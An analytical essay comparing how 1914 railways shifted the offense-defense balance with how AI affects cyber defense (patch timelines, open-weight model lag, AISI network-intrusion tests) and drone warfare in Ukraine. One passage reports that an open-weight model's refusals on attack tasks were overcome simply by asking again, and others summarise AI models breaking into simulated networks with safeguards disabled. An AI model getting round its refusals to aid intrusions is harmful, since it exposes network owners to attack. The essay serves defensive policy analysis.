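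Garfinkel and Dafoe describe three ways in which technology can shift the balance between offense and defense. It can create a new form of conflict, change what given forces can achieve against each other, or increase the forces that each side brings. Railways did the last two. The trench front fits this account quite well, since the armies that railways could feed were large enough to hold a continuous line in the west but not to man the line as densely in the east.

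Their simple model, however, leaves out what the railways did for reserves, because it assumes that no reinforcements arrive during the battle and that the defender cannot foresee the point of attack. They report that allowing for reinforcements does not overturn the basic pattern but can change where the turning point comes. In the row with two units on each side, the attacker strikes two points with one unit each, and the defender has 0.2 at each, where he needs 0.5. If a fast railway and good information let him send another 0.3 to each in time, the attacker does not break through. The 0.6 units he needs are about three-eighths of the troops standing idle at the other eight points. Without those reinforcements, on the model's assumptions, both armies would have to grow to five units, two and a half times their size, before the defender was safe.

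When both sides scale up, the defender gains in the end only if he can cover everything an attacker might hit. Garfinkel and Dafoe get the same rise and fall from a model in which attackers and defenders search for unknown flaws in software. If a program has ten flaws and each side finds one at random, the attacker can expect to hold 0.9 flaws that the defender has missed. That number rises to 2.5 when each side finds five, and falls to zero when each finds all ten. In a missile attack on a ship, by contrast, if both sides double their missiles, each interceptor still has the same chance of missing, so twice as many attacking missiles get through. The defender probably cannot launch interceptors densely enough to stop that, because they would get in each other's way.

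### Five conditions

The 1914 campaigns suggest that faster preparation strengthens the defender when five conditions hold:

1. The gain works mainly on ground the defender controls.
2. It stops at the boundary, so an attacker who crosses loses it.
3. The attacker cannot quickly capture or rebuild what produces it.
4. The defender learns in time where the attack will fall.
5. The defender has reserves, and someone with the authority to send them.

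The five conditions rest on an unstated assumption that troops already at the front can hold on for a day or two, or at least retreat in good order. In 1915, firepower gave them that ability. Garfinkel and Dafoe list something similar as the first property that produces their scaling pattern. The conditions also come mostly from one war, so cases where one of them failed are more informative than further examples where all five held.

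A defender gains little from fighting on ground it controls unless it has working transport behind the threatened sector. At the Marne, both armies had excellent railways at home, but only the French were fighting at home. The Russians were also defending in Galicia in 1915, but they had few lines, many of them single track. The transport doesn't have to run on rails, as the French showed at Verdun, where they managed with trucks and a narrow-gauge line.

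Faster preparation helps the defender most when the attacker can't keep that speed past the border. In 1914 the German corps had to leave their trains near the frontier and walk. If they had been able to keep moving as fast, the French would have gained much less from transferring troops by rail. That is roughly what happened in 1940, when German tanks and trucks reached the Channel ten days after the invasion began and French reserves could no longer count on moving faster than the enemy. The comparison is imperfect because France had also sent its best mobile reserves into Belgium, and the Maginot Line, its fortified front, did not cover the Belgian border.

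The boundary must also be some distance from whatever the attacker wants. In 1866 Moltke's armies got off their trains on the edge of Bohemia and fought the decisive battle a few days' march away. They lost the use of their railway, as the Germans did in 1914, but the war ended before this did them much harm.

Faster preparation strengthens defense when the attacker cannot quickly take over the defender's equipment. In 1914 Belgian and French demolitions kept the German railhead falling behind the infantry for about three weeks, long enough for the French to assemble an army beside Paris. By 1915 the Germans had repaired the captured lines and were using them for their own defense. When the French attacked in Champagne, the German X Corps came down from Belgium over track that the Allies had held a year earlier.

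Strong defense does not always protect the victim of an attack. Jervis noted that an attacker who can quickly put up good defenses may keep what he seized at the start, and he gave the German hold on France as his example. Demolition saved the French army in September 1914, but it did not recover the lost territory.

**Defenders need to know where the attack will fall.** Reserves that arrive quickly at the wrong place are of little use. Plan XVII put most of the French army in the east while the main German force marched through Belgium, and Joffre had time to correct the mistake only because the Germans had to advance on Paris on foot. In 1915, long bombardments before an attack warned the defenders where it would come.

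Before the Normandy landings of June 1944, the Germans expected an invasion but did not know where it would come. Garfinkel and Dafoe describe how a long Allied disinformation campaign forced them to spread their troops over many plausible beaches. The Allies could then concentrate more men at the real landing sites than the defenders had there. Even so, the Allies suffered heavy casualties getting ashore, and one beach was so crowded that more troops would hardly have helped. Allied air forces had also spent months bombing the French railways, so German reserves would probably have been late even if their commanders had guessed the location correctly. Normandy therefore cannot show how much the deception would have achieved without the bombing, but it does show that long warning of an attack is not enough if the defender doesn't know where it will come.

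In 1914, Joffre had both reserves and central control. He could take corps from the east and still order Castelnau to hold Nancy without them. Moltke had less control, since Crown Prince Rupprecht and the Kaiser blocked his attempt to take troops from Lorraine.

The French had trains in 1870 but lacked the control needed to use them well. By autumn 1918, the Germans in Champagne still had good railways and experienced staffs, but they had few fresh divisions to move, and the French broke through.

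## What the railway case suggests for AI in cyber defense

In *Crisis Instability and Preemption* (2017), the historian Francis Gavin asked what governments could learn from the railways of July 1914 about cyber capabilities, meaning the tools and skills for breaking into computer systems, spying on them or shutting them down. He found four similarities. Railways and cyber tools are both most useful to a state that also has conventional forces, since neither can defeat and occupy a country on its own. Both developed as civilian technologies, which makes hostile preparations hard to recognize. Both connected countries more closely and so made them more vulnerable to each other. Both also shorten the time leaders have to decide.

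The differences Gavin lists are at least as important as the similarities. Anyone could count a country's tracks before 1914, and a troop train had an obvious origin and could go only where the rails went. Cyber capabilities consist mainly of software and the people who write it, so a government can hide them, change them during a conflict and deny having used them. Small groups can have them too. Gavin calls the analogy imperfect at best and leaves open whether cyber capabilities mainly favor the side that moves first or can also strengthen defense.

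His material could hardly have settled that question. He was writing about the crisis before the war, when the speed at which armies concentrated mattered, and did not discuss the campaigns, in which French reserves moved faster than German infantry. His main worry is that a government may strike early for fear of losing its chance. Whether defenders can hold their networks is a separate question, and the conditions that decided whether railways helped defenders are a better guide to it.

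### Where the conditions hold and where they fail

French trains in 1914 ran on ground the French controlled, and software makers have a similar advantage. They hold the source code and can search it for flaws before releasing a program, while an attacker often has only the finished product. This advantage is smaller for open-source software, which much of the internet depends on, because anyone can read its code. Companies also control their own networks. Andrew Lohn (2025), in *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, points out that they can slow down suspicious connections, require a person to approve dangerous actions such as deleting important files, and run powerful AI on large servers. An intruder may have to use less computing power to avoid setting off alarms.

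German trains stopped helping the attack at the Belgian border, but AI has no such boundary. A model can find a flaw in a program for an attacker as well as for the program's maker, and it works as well in the victim's network as in the attacker's. Until recently, the closest equivalent limit on cyberattacks was the need for skilled people, who might have to work on one intrusion for weeks. *Tipping the Scales*, Caleb Withers's 2025 study of this limit for the think tank CNAS, finds that AI had so far benefited defenders, who used it to respond to new threats on a large scale. Withers warns that systems able to run whole operations by themselves could reverse this. That would help attackers much as tanks and trucks did in 1940.

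Defenders can restore some of the friction. Lohn mentions password lockouts and limits on how fast an outsider can copy data. Like the explosives in the Belgian tunnels, these measures work only if defenders set them up beforehand. In May 2025 Lohn thought layers of defenses looked promising against large numbers of capable attackers, but he later became less hopeful. CSET's *Anthropic's AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025), a summary by the Georgetown University research center where he works, reports his warning that layered defense can break down against attackers who adapt and operate at scale.

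A company rarely sees an intruder preparing to attack, for the reasons Gavin gives, whereas French airmen could see the German columns turning past Paris. But the company can look for its own weak points, and attackers have so far mostly used familiar methods. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), a yearly study by the American telecommunications company, found that less than 2.5 percent of the AI-assisted malware observations involved techniques with at most one earlier example.

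The equivalent of reserves is the time of people who can repair software, and nobody has Joffre's power to send them where they are needed. Volunteers maintain many open-source projects, and a software maker usually cannot force its customers to install an update. *Security Stagflation*, from the nonprofit Center for Internet Security, describes programs that paid outsiders to report flaws but closed because their staff could not check all the reports. Better tools for finding flaws can make that overload worse.

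The only remaining condition is that the attacker cannot quickly capture or rebuild whatever makes the defender fast. For AI, this depends on how soon attackers get a model as good as the defenders' and how much the defenders can do before then.

### Finding, fixing and installing

Defenders who get a new model first have a head start. They close a flaw in time if

**time to find + fix + install < time to get an equal model + build an attack**

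Both sides of the comparison start on the day defenders first have a model that can find the flaw. All three steps on the left are necessary because a fix protects no one until it is installed.

Some of these times are on record. In April 2026 Anthropic (2026), an AI company, announced Project Glasswing, which gave firms such as Apple, Google and Microsoft early use of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it was withholding from the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, most of the roughly 50 partners each found hundreds of serious flaws in their own software within a month. Thirty days is a fair guess for the search, although it leaves out much of the checking. Serious flaws in the open-source projects that Anthropic scanned itself took two weeks on average to fix.

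Installing patches takes longer. Verizon found that in 2025 the median time to completely patch a flaw that CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, lists as already in use by attackers was 43 days, up from 32 the year before. Organizations fully patched only 26 percent of these flaws, down from 38 percent. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* reports that the sample covered more than 13,000 organizations, and that the median one had 16 such flaws to patch, up from 11 in 2024.

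For many attackers, the wait ends when someone releases an equally capable open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that two leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models, which users can reach only through the developer. In a later AISI test, a model typically needed about 15 hours to break into a simulated company network. That is short compared with a wait of months, so the table leaves out the time to build an attack.

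| Case | Find | Fix | Install | Total days | To spare if the wait is 4 months | To spare if the wait is 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One flaw, fixed at average speed | 30 | 14 | 43 | 87 | 35 days | 126 days |
| Four flaws, fixed one after another | 30 | 56 | 43 | 129 | 7 days late | 84 days |
| One flaw, fix takes 90 days | 30 | 90 | 43 | 163 | 41 days late | 50 days |
| Ten flaws, fixed one after another | 30 | 140 | 43 | 213 | 91 days late | None |

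The second row is close to the open-source average. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects and expected to confirm nearly 3,900 serious flaws, or a little under four per project. A project with only one or two maintainers may well have to handle them one at a time. The 90 days in the third row are the usual deadline before the finder makes a flaw public.

As with a corps moving by rail, a long queue takes up most of the time. Cutting the search from 30 days to one would save 29 days, however many flaws there were. In the last row, doubling the number of maintainers would save 70 days if they could share the work evenly.

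The install time is a median, so half the cases take longer. Saeed Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, writes that 35 percent of the instances of these flaws were still open four weeks after CISA listed them, and that about 9 percent, some 47 million, were unlikely to be closed soon. CISA lists the most urgent flaws, so ordinary ones probably wait longer still.

But Abbasi also gives a median of nine days from detecting a flaw to closing it. He probably counts single instances, while Verizon counts the time until a whole organization has finished. If installation took nine days, defenders would gain 34 days in every row, and they would finish in time in the four-flaw case even with a four-month wait. His firm, Qualys, supplied data to Verizon and promotes automated repair, so it has an interest in presenting manual patching as hopeless. The nine-day figure is more believable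 because it doesn't help that case.

A published fix can also show attackers where the flaw was. By convention, whoever found the flaw withholds the details for about 45 days after a patch comes out to give users time to install it. That is two days longer than Verizon's median.

### How long attackers have to wait

AISI tested the models on 70 short tasks, each requiring a particular skill, and on a simulated attack on a company network, which requires linking many steps together. On the short tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a model five months older than itself. In the simulated attack, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far as a weaker model than that one, released seven months before DeepSeek V4-Pro. It was more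 than seven months behind on this test, so the headline range understates its lag.

In AISI's tests of models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months. The open-weight models were also cheaper to use. AISI put a full-length run on the simulated network at about $85 with either of two closed Anthropic models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but asking again overcame the refusal. Once a developer has published a model's parameters, it cannot withdraw them or monitor how people use them.

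It is less clear that the same lag applies to the models that matter most. AISI warns that its estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. If the lag did apply, an open-weight match for Mythos Preview would have appeared between August and November. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that a joint British and American test found the Chinese model Kimi K3 ahead of GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading American models at attacking software. This result fits the old lag as well as a longer one, because Kimi K3's developer had planned to publish the model's parameters at the end of July, less than four months after Mythos Preview was announced.

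Anthropic expected a longer wait. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published in June, it said many other AI companies would have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, or 8 to 14 months after Mythos Preview was announced. Even the ten-flaw case would then leave defenders at least a month to spare. But this was a forecast, whereas AISI had measured its lag, and AISI ranked GPT-5.5's jump in the same month alongside that of Mythos Preview.

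Some attackers do not wait for a better model, because they already know of a flaw that the software's maker does not. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a report from Google's security consultancy Mandiant, estimates that in 2025 attackers began using a flaw, on average, seven days before a patch for it existed. The average was 63 days after the patch in 2018 and one day before it in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. AI cannot have caused most of that drop, which came before AI models were any good at this work. Defenders cannot patch these flaws before attackers first use them, but an AI search may still shorten the time an intruder can go on using them.

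Attackers use only a small share of the flaws that become public. *Threat Landscape Report Infographic*, from the security company Rapid7, puts the share at 0.8 percent in 2025, up from less than 0.1 percent in 2022. A defender who knew which flaws these would be could ignore the rest, much as a commander with good intelligence could leave most of his front thinly held. But if AI makes attacks easy to build, the share will probably keep rising, and choosing which flaws to fix first will help less.

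### What early access gave defenders

Defenders did best where the same organization owned the code and repaired it. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with an earlier Anthropic model two versions before. Businesses using a weaker, publicly available model on their own code patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic explains that these businesses were repairing their own software, whereas open-source fixes usually need volunteers and a formal disclosure process.

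Open-source repairs went much more slowly. Anthropic's scan turned up 6,202 possible flaws that the model rated serious. By late May, independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had checked 1,752 of them and found that 91 percent were real and 62 percent were serious. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75, or 14 percent. It had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes.

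In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) called the project a "fantastic PR move". He objects that almost nothing had been patched, that Anthropic refuses to release the details, and that Mythos Preview is no better than other models at finding flaws. He is right that few flaws in open-source software had been patched, although Anthropic replies that many reports were still inside the 90-day window and that it probably undercounts repairs. He is also right that outsiders cannot check most of the figures, but publishing the details of unpatched flaws would help attackers. His claim about the model is harder to judge. AISI's independent tests found it better than earlier models at simulated attacks, but that is a different skill from searching source code.

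In June Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. It thinks hundreds of thousands of organizations will eventually need tools like these. Organizations outside the program benefit when a partner repairs software they use, but they have to install the repair themselves, and they cannot search their own code with a comparable model until one becomes public. By then attackers may have one too. These organizations would then have no head start, and without one the defender loses in every row of the table.

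Early access therefore helps most when it goes to the makers of widely used software. The railway equivalent would be double-tracking the few lines that carry traffic for every sector. Anthropic seems to have chosen its partners on this basis, since it estimates that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

### What AI models have done as attackers

In April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 percent of attempts at expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It also tested the model on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that it later used to compare open-weight models. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI thinks it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts. A newer version completed it in six, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes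 the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations from AISI*. The network was small and weakly defended, and nobody was watching for intruders.

AISI then spent five months building a harder network, called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models broke into it in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, and its median run took about 15 hours and cost $168. AISI had not expected any model released in 2026 to break into the network.

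AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, and the network again had no human defenders. The test resembles an attack on a trench line with no reserves behind it, so it shows that the attacker can get in but not how far he would get once noticed. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organization or evade a capable security team. But he also thinks many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one.

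There was less evidence of harm outside the laboratory, at least until the end of 2025. Verizon found that the median attacker in its data had used AI to help with 15 known techniques, and some with 40 or 50. Kutscher reports malware that queries AI models while it runs, but he doesn't consider 2025 the year AI directly caused breaches, and he attributes most successful intrusions to ordinary human and organizational failures. Both datasets end before Mythos Preview existed, so they don't cover what attackers have done with newer models.

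Reports from late 2026 are more worrying but give little detail. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions separate AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. Engadget reports that some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions were down for days after an AI-powered hack. Neither account explains how much the AI contributed, or whether the attackers could have done the same without it.

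AI has also made it easier to exploit unfinished repairs. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes tests in which one model continued a different model's attack inside a target, which saved time and money. A defender who removes an intruder but leaves some of the damage unrepaired may therefore face a faster attack next time.

### Shortening the defender's side

Defenders have little control over how long attackers must wait for a comparable model, but they have more control over how long installation takes. Most of the 43 days seem to be spent waiting for approval, testing and a convenient time to restart machines. The NCSC now advises organizations to deal with flaws within hours. If installation took two days instead of 43, even a flaw whose fix took the full 90 days would be closed after 122 days, just inside a four-month wait. The NCSC recommends taking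 systems offline if nobody can patch or monitor them properly, much as an army short of reserves shortened its front.

Lohn wants governments to fund live patching, which repairs a system without stopping it. He also warns that a faulty patch can do as much damage as the attack it was meant to prevent, so he would rather reward AI developers for reliability than for novel abilities. This risk explains part of the delay in patching, since administrators who test a patch for weeks are often making sure it won't harm the business. An AI that wrote and tested dependable patches would shorten both fixing and installing, which take up most of the defender's time in every row of the table.

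Lohn's companion study, *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collects nine published arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace and nine that defenders do, and finds no single answer to which side AI will help. But in his shorter paper, he says AI is likely to make networks safer as long as it does not find new flaws faster than defenders using AI can deal with them. The measurements from 2026 suggest that a software company repairing its own code can keep up, while a volunteer with ten reports to work through, or a hospital that installs updates every few months, probably can't.

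Defenders' best protection may be software in which a whole class of flaws cannot occur. Lohn recommends funding mathematical proofs that a program is secure in particular respects, because even a very capable model could not find a flaw that a proof had ruled out. Developers would then have to repair only the parts without such proofs. So far, only a few small pieces of software and hardware have been proven secure in this way.

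## What the railway case suggests for AI in war between armies

AI should change reinforcement time less than railways did, except where planning took most of the time. The trains of 1914 sped up the journey itself. AI can shorten the work before a movement and guide a weapon over its last kilometers, but the speed in between still depends on trucks, fuel, factories and stocks. Troops and shells take hours or days to arrive however quickly a staff decides to send them, whereas a software patch reaches a hospital's computers in seconds and people cause most of the delay in installing it.

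### Planning a move and supplying it

To plan a move, a staff needs to know where its units are, what the roads and railways can carry, and where there is fuel. The staff turns this information into orders, and then the units load, travel and unload. AI can shorten only the staff's part. *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, claims that AI already cuts decision time from days to minutes.

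How much instant planning helps depends on how long the move itself takes. The German corps that needed 85 hours to go 300 kilometers by rail would have gained little. If its railway staff took 12 hours to write the timetable (an assumption), instant planning would have cut the total from 97 hours to 85. A modern brigade driving 150 kilometers at 30 kilometers an hour, with three hours to load and unload, needs eight hours. If its planning also took 12 hours, instant planning would cut the total from 20 hours to eight.

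Those hours are worth more to a defender. An attacker can spend weeks on his plan, as the French did before Champagne, while the defender can't write his orders until he knows where the attack is coming. The attacker also gains once his first plan breaks down. At Loos, better planning might have got the British reserves forward sooner, though they would still have had to advance on foot.

Supply forecasting has a similar limit. Units report what they have used, a staff estimates what they will need, a depot releases the supplies, and trucks carry them forward. Better estimates might have helped the German supreme command decide which army should get scarce shells in September 1914, but a thousand wagons could still have delivered only 140 tons a day over 100 kilometers.

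Forecasts also need good records. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) argues that commercial AI succeeds because it has suitable institutions around it, and that war may not offer such conditions. A depot in an army's own country, with regular deliveries and working telephones, is much more like a commercial warehouse than a dump on captured ground is, so forecasting probably works better for an army at home.

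### Spotting an army as it gathers

In September 1914 airmen saw the German columns turn past Paris. In Ukraine much of the work of spotting enemy movements goes through Delta, software that combines drone video, satellite images, sensor readings and reports into one live map. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), Delta began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew for soldiers in the Donbas. The Ukrainian defense ministry made it mandatory for all units in August 2025.

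AI helps recognize the objects that sensors detect and combine the reports, but people still judge what the enemy is doing and decide what to send in response. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026) summarizes an interview-based CSIS report that found software could recognize tanks, vehicles and infantry at about one kilometer on average in combat, up from 300 meters.

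The same report describes Zvook, a network of microphones that identify drones by their sound from up to 4.8 kilometers away and alert Delta within 12 seconds. A drone flying at 180 kilometers an hour covers that distance in 96 seconds, which leaves about 84 seconds after the alert. Each station costs around $500, and the network covers some 20,000 square kilometers. If every station detected drones out to its full range and no two overlapped, about 280 stations could cover that area, for $140,000. The real number must be higher, but the network is still cheap.

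Fixed sensors favor the army that already holds the ground. An army that advances 30 kilometers leaves its microphones behind, much as the German corps left their trains. Delta also takes reports that civilians send through a chatbot, and an invader can expect fewer of those. Satellites and drones, however, serve both sides.

Attackers may also use AI to hide. Burdette (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, summarizes a report he co-wrote for RAND, an American research organization, which recommends that the U.S. military invest in mass and deception. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won*, Burdette and his co-authors imagine "fog of war machines" that would direct decoys, fake radio traffic, and schedule troop movements during gaps in satellite coverage. An article in War on the Rocks uses the same phrase for automated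 systems that plan deception. Such a machine would most help a commander who has to gather a large force without being seen, usually the attacker.

ScienceBlog also reports the argument that fusing sensor data is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. The argument is weaker than it sounds, because a defender only needs to know roughly where to send his reserves.

So far, searchers have the advantage in Ukraine. The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank that follows the war closely, reports in *Ukraine's Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* (2026) that neither side has been able to mass infantry or heavy equipment within 30 kilometers of the front.

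### What AI does in a drone strike

Most of the drones that keep armies apart in Ukraine have human pilots. The most common type is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft carrying explosives, steered by a pilot wearing video goggles. According to CSIS, each strike takes three to six people: a pilot, someone watching the sensors, an engineer for the explosives and a commander who decides whether to attack.

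Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn (2026), in *How Ukraine’s Drone Innovation Reversed Russia’s Momentum*, put drones' share of casualties in the frontline zone at 75 to 85 percent. Molloy (2026), in *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army based on 38 interviews, puts it at about 80 percent and attributes 60 to 70 percent of damaged or destroyed Russian equipment to drones. A hacked Russian registry that journalists analyzed provides a partial check on the casualty figures. It lists 194,885 soldiers killed in combat, 177,009 of them (91 percent) by explosions or shrapnel (UA.News, *Overnight, Ukrainian defense forces struck a Russian airfield and an oil facility*, 2026). This fits the estimates but cannot confirm them, because artillery shells and mines also produce shrapnel.

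AI mainly takes over the last part of a drone's flight. Jamming often cuts the radio link as the drone nears its target, and the pilot loses control. With AI guidance, the pilot picks the target and the drone steers itself the rest of the way. According to the CSIS interviews, this raises the hit rate from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, so one or two drones do the work of eight or nine. One guidance module costs $50 to $100.

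Ukraine used more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025, according to Molloy. Raising their hit rate from 15 to 75 percent would increase the number of targets hit each month from 30,000 to 150,000, for an extra $10 to $20 million a month in modules. This increase is an upper limit, since not every drone attacks and not every unit gets such results. Some of the evidence also comes from manufacturers. The head of one company told the Kyiv Independent that a brigade using his product had raised its hit rate from 20 to 80 percent.

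A drone operator quoted by Euromaidan Press was less impressed, calling AI targeting "raw, unfinished tech" that lost track of vehicles on uneven ground. An industry figure in the same article thought Russia had done better by steering drones through fiber-optic cable, which no one can jam. If AI guidance followed moving targets badly, it would threaten dug-in defenders more than advancing vehicles. But according to the CSIS report, the most widely used system can track targets moving at up to 80 kilometers an hour, and Axe (2026) writes in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* that the technology spread widely among FPV drones from 2025 and among longer-range ones in 2026.

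The standstill in Ukraine is weak evidence about AI because it began before drones with AI were in wide use. The front became largely static in late 2023, and Ukraine bought its first 10,000 drones with AI in 2024, equal to half a percent of the about two million drones produced that year. Remotely piloted drones, mines and artillery therefore created the standstill, and AI has so far made some of those drones more reliable.

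Kasapoglu (2026) already describes a battle fought at "machine speed", which is hard to reconcile with crews of three to six people. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* is inconsistent. It states that nobody has fielded a drone that does everything alone from start to finish, but later that Russia is fielding "fully autonomous systems". The first statement adds that Russia's V2U has come closest, and is probably the more careful one.

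Guidance software can't help an army that has run out of drones. Molloy reports that seven Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones in 2022, and that more than 500 companies made 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025. (Molloy calls this a 900 percent increase, but it is 900-fold.) Horowitz and colleagues estimate the 2025 total at only four million, counting robotic systems of all kinds. They report that 38 percent of Ukraine's drones still relied on Chinese components that year, and that defense factories able to produce $25 to $40 billion worth of equipment were underused for lack of capital.

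### Trucks and trains behind the front

In 1914, French troop trains ran on lines the enemy could not reach. In Ukraine, both armies can now hit vehicles far behind the front. The Institute for the Study of War estimates that small drones make any movement dangerous within 15 to 25 kilometers of the front, while Trimble, in *Ukraine Leverages Drone Warfare As New Offensive Season Begins*, gives 10 to 15. In the spring of 2026, Ukraine began using longer-range drones to hunt supply vehicles beyond that zone. All the distances below except the last come from the institute.

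| Distance behind the front | What Ukrainian drones did |
|---|---|
| 25–60 km | Patrolled the roads around Donetsk |
| Over 100 km | Hit fuel trucks near Mariupol and on the highway to Donetsk |
| Over 160 km | Hit vehicles on the coastal highway toward Crimea, by Russian accounts |
| Up to 300 km | Maximum range of the newest mid-range drones, according to NDTV's *How Ukraine's Latest Drone Strategy Is Targeting Russia's Supply Lines* |

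The Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine's new middle strike drone campaign aims to strangle Russian logistics* (2026) reports that the monitoring group Tochnyi located 55 strikes on Russian supply vehicles in April and 130 in May. NDTV, citing an analyst who spoke to CNN, reports that 20 trains have also been hit since January, many of them carrying fuel. These counts include only strikes that someone filmed and published, so the real numbers are higher. Even so, 130 strikes in a month is about four a day, which is few for an army this large.

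Strikes can also hurt supply without hitting a truck. Before this campaign, Ukraine's mid-range drones had mostly targeted air defenses, command centers and ammunition dumps. A former drone operator told the Kyiv Independent that those strikes had made some Russian units cut their diesel use by up to 20 percent, and had pushed some depots and command posts back into Russia. As with the horse wagons, longer trips mean fewer deliveries. A truck that drives 300 kilometers a day can make three round trips from a depot 50 kilometers away, ignoring loading time, but only one from a depot 150 kilometers away. Forcing the depot back that far cuts the truck's deliveries by two-thirds.

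The Ukrainian drone commander Robert Brovdi claimed that freight over the Chonhar route into Crimea fell by more than 70 percent within two weeks, according to The Indian Express' *How Ukraine's new drone strategy is choking Russia's war machine*. But Russia sent supplies by other routes, as armies did in 1915 when aircraft damaged a single junction. The analyst Rob Lee told the Kyiv Independent that the drone campaign would have some effect on Russian attacks but that its overall impact was still unclear.

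It is also unclear how much AI added. The drone that Russian bloggers blame most is the Hornet, which costs about $5,000, carries a five-kilogram warhead and can partly aim itself. Lee stresses the Starlink satellite terminal that Ukraine's Azov Corps fitted to the Hornet, which gave the drone more range and made it harder to jam. The bloggers credit both the terminal and the partial self-aiming.

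An army that relies on a satellite link also risks being cut off by the provider, a risk Joffre did not face with his railways. On 1 February 2026 SpaceX, which runs Starlink, cut off Russian users in Ukraine. The Institute for the Study of War thinks the cutoff helped the Ukrainian counterattacks but did not cause them, since the counterattacks had begun by 29 January.

Drones attack a defender's supplies as well. Early in 2025 a Russian drone unit called Rubikon began hunting vehicles on the Ukrainian army's supply roads. The institute credits this method with much of Russia's success at Pokrovsk. The city fell after a 22-month campaign, even though the Ukrainian troops there were on their own ground with roads behind them, the position that saved the French in 1914. Re: Russia describes a strip up to 20 kilometers wide in which it is almost impossible to organize supply or evacuate the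 wounded. A defender's reserves also have to cross that strip.

Drones slow both an advance and the reinforcements sent to stop it, so they do more harm to the side that must move more. That is usually the attacker, who needs to gather troops and then keep supplying them as they go forward. At Pokrovsk the Russians largely avoided this problem by sending infantry forward in very small groups, but this made their advance slower.

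### Who gains on the battlefield

The Russian advance has slowed sharply. The Institute for the Study of War measured Russian gains of 9.76 square kilometers a day in the first four months of 2025 and 2.9 in the same months of 2026, excluding ground that Russian soldiers had only infiltrated. Over a front of about 1,100 kilometers, the average advance fell from roughly nine meters a day to under three. Horowitz and colleagues conclude that Ukraine's advances make it easier for the country to keep defending itself. CEPA, another think tank, calls the zone of drones an effective defense but not a decisive one, because Russia adapted during 2025 and Ukrainian units were short of drones.

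The same institute also makes the best case that drones can help an attacker. In February and March 2026, Ukrainian armored vehicles got up to 19 kilometers behind what had been the Russian positions. The Ukrainians had first struck air defenses, supply roads and drone crews. Then, by one Russian blogger's account, they flew 300 to 400 drones at once over a small sector about 20 kilometers deep. This resembles the bombardments of 1915 and 1918, which could also silence a sector for a time. Russia responded much as Falkenhayn had. According to the institute, it probably moved elite units sideways from around Pokrovsk to the south, at the expense of its main offensive. In May 2026 the institute judged that neither side could yet make a large breakthrough.

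RAND's argument for large numbers of cheap machines also applies to both attackers and defenders. It uses Lanchester's square law, a model from the First World War in which a force's strength is its quality times the square of its size. ScienceBlog gives the example of 300 excellent robotic fighters, each nine times as deadly as its opponent, against 950 simpler ones. The excellent force scores 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the simpler force scores 950², or 902,500, so the simpler force wins with about 300 aircraft left. All 950 simpler fighters would cost about as much as 200 crewed Chinese J-20s, based on RAND's estimate that a J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as one of them.

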